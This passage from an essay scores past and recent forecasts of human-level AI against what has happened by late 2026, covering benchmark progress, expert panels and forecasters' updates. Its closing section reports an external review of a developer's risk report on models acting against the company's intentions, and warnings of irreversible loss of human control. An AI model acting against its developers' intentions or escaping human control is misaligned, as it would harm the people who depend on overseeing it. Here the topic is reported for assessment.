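Someone who had considered the poll's forecast and Legg's equally credible should now favour the poll's by 58 to 42, which is barely a change. If HLMI had arrived, the evidence would have been stronger, favouring Legg's forecast over the poll's by 42 / 19 ≈ 2.2 to one. It would have favoured Legg's over Nilsson's by about five to one, since Nilsson gave about 8% to arrival by 2026, assuming his first 10% built up evenly from 2011. Because HLMI has not arrived, the evidence favours Nilsson's forecast over Legg's, but only by 1.6 to one.

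Loosemore is the exception. He put the chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2025 at just 10%, compared with about 83% in the poll. That makes his forecast worse than the poll's by a ratio of about eight to one, although he could argue about what counts as human-level.

Waiting until 2050 will give only limited evidence about which forecast was better. If there is still no HLMI by then, that outcome will have had a probability of 10% in Legg's forecast and about 39% in the poll, a ratio of about four to one. Forecasts this broad honestly admit ignorance, but they are also flawed because they are very hard to discredit with a single event.

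A yes-or-no test also leaves out progress short of HLMI. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years, which implied another eighty years at a constant pace. Language models now write, translate and answer questions about texts at least as well as most people, so the pace in her subfield was far from constant. Hanson's own forecast of "at least a century" for AI as a whole, and Scott Aaronson's of "a few thousand years", rested on a similar sense that progress was slow. Nothing has strictly refuted these two forecasts either, but they are now the hardest from the period to defend.

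### Two nearer predictions

At the end of 2011 Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. By the end of 2019 there were separate learned systems for basic vision, hearing, movement and language, but nobody had combined them all.

In 2022 DeepMind, Legg's company, published Gato, a single network that played Atari games, described pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Readers who returned to Legg's prediction disagreed about whether Gato met it. One thought Gato confirmed the prediction three years late. Another thought it came surprisingly close, and guessed that someone could have built such a system by 2019 with enough effort.

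Taken literally, Legg's prediction was wrong. He said he expected to see the system, so it isn't enough that one was possible, and Gato did not process sound. But his eight-year forecast was off by about two and a half years, and he made it when most researchers thought the idea fanciful. The prediction is slightly less impressive than it would be from an outsider, because he helped run the laboratory that built Gato and so had some power to make it come true.

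The other near-term date comes from Amodei, who in October 2013 mentioned 10 or 20 years (2023 to 2033) for a system that sees about as well as the human visual cortex. This was part of a hypothetical example, so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered forecast.

AI systems can now name the objects in a photograph, read the text in it and explain what is happening, which is far more than the ImageNet winners could do. But the visual cortex also guides a hand to a cup and follows a ball through the air, and LeCun still thinks AI understands the physical world much less well than animals do. The predicted timing therefore looks reasonable, but the question is still open. Amodei correctly supposed that such a system would work statistically, in ways nobody could follow in detail, which mattered more to his argument than the timing.

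### Forecasts of the past two years

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they name a test and a date. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

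He included his own mistakes. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He explained this partly by saying he had not fully appreciated that, if scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

AI advanced in mathematics sooner than most researchers expected. Researchers in 2016 thought AI was almost fifty years from doing original high-level mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which over 1,000 researchers answered, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts on a 2025 forecasting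 panel put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven problems in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date.

Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus has been more accurate in his warnings about common sense than in his judgement of what would prove difficult.

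All this evidence covers a short period and mostly concerns benchmarks, on which progress happened to be fast. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and they were right. That matters for HLMI because it is defined by performance in professions. There is no sign yet in the economy that machines can do most jobs, though companies may be slow to adopt a machine that could already do much of the work.

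Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive still vary very widely, partly because people mean different things by it. In October 2026 *State of AI*, an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, listed "AGI 2027" among its predictions without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to mark the prediction right or wrong. Lee (2026) complains about the missing definition in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The LEAP panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026 its experts and superforecasters gave a median date of 2050.

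The panel's forecast of 2050 matches the one the TOP100 gave in 2013, although the TOP100 were asked about a machine that could be less expert but also had to do physical jobs. The panel finished answering in May, four months before OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium problem. If its members underestimated the pace of progress here as much as they did in the forecasts Todd checked, 2050 is too late. However, an error about a benchmark 18 months away is a poor guide to how large an error about AGI might be.

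At the other extreme is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. This means a system so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give it up. In August, the most bullish of the forecasters had given an even chance of this happening by 2029.

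They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about the speed of progress at Anthropic. METR thought the company was advancing about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to three times possible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a scale where speeds multiply, AI alone then makes progress

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. Lifland and his colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made errors. A single rough estimate from one company moved their date a long way, and METR's own range is wide enough to move it back. Still, the contrast with 2016 is remarkable. Researchers then ranked their own profession as the last on a long list that AI would master, eighty years away. Alexander suspected that they knew in detail how hard AI research was and had only a vague idea of how people write bestsellers,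 which they expected machines to manage in 26 years.

Legg has kept to one forecast for longer than anyone else in this history. He told TIME in 2023 that he still saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot*.

This looks like consistency, but it's a much bolder claim than the old one. Legg's curve of 2011 had already used up 43% of its probability by the end of 2026. If human-level AI did not exist by then, the curve gave it only about a 12% chance of arriving in 2027:

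(50% − 43%) / (100% − 43%) ≈ 12%.

To get from there to 65%, he must either have become far more confident because of what he has seen since 2011, or have a less capable machine in mind than he did then. The word "minimal" suggests that the second is at least part of the explanation.

### What nobody has been able to score

The forecasts of danger cannot be tested yet because they depend on AI that does not exist as of December 2026. Müller and Bostrom's respondents estimated the chance of catastrophe once high-level machine intelligence exists, and Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" applied to the first year or so after human-level AI. Humanity's survival so far therefore supports neither the alarmed nor the unconcerned.

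The best available evidence comes from inspections of existing systems. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

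This offers some reassurance to a sceptic of 2013, because the models are safe for the reason sceptics usually gave, that they can't do enough. But it holds only while the models remain this limited, and METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic implies that their abilities are growing quickly. Yudkowsky's old objection that a good record among weaker machines is limited evidence about stronger ones also applies, and the reviewers were not sure that the record was complete.

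Researchers who have spent years on making powerful AI behave as its creators intend have reached different conclusions about the problem. In 2023 Legg told TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would have worked out how to do it by 2028. He thought the answer might look obvious in hindsight. In 2011 he had doubted that anyone could do much before they understood how such a machine would work, so he had become more hopeful as the machines became more concrete. Paul Christiano, who now works at Anthropic, became less hopeful. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Both men expect very capable AI soon, and they have seen much of the same evidence.
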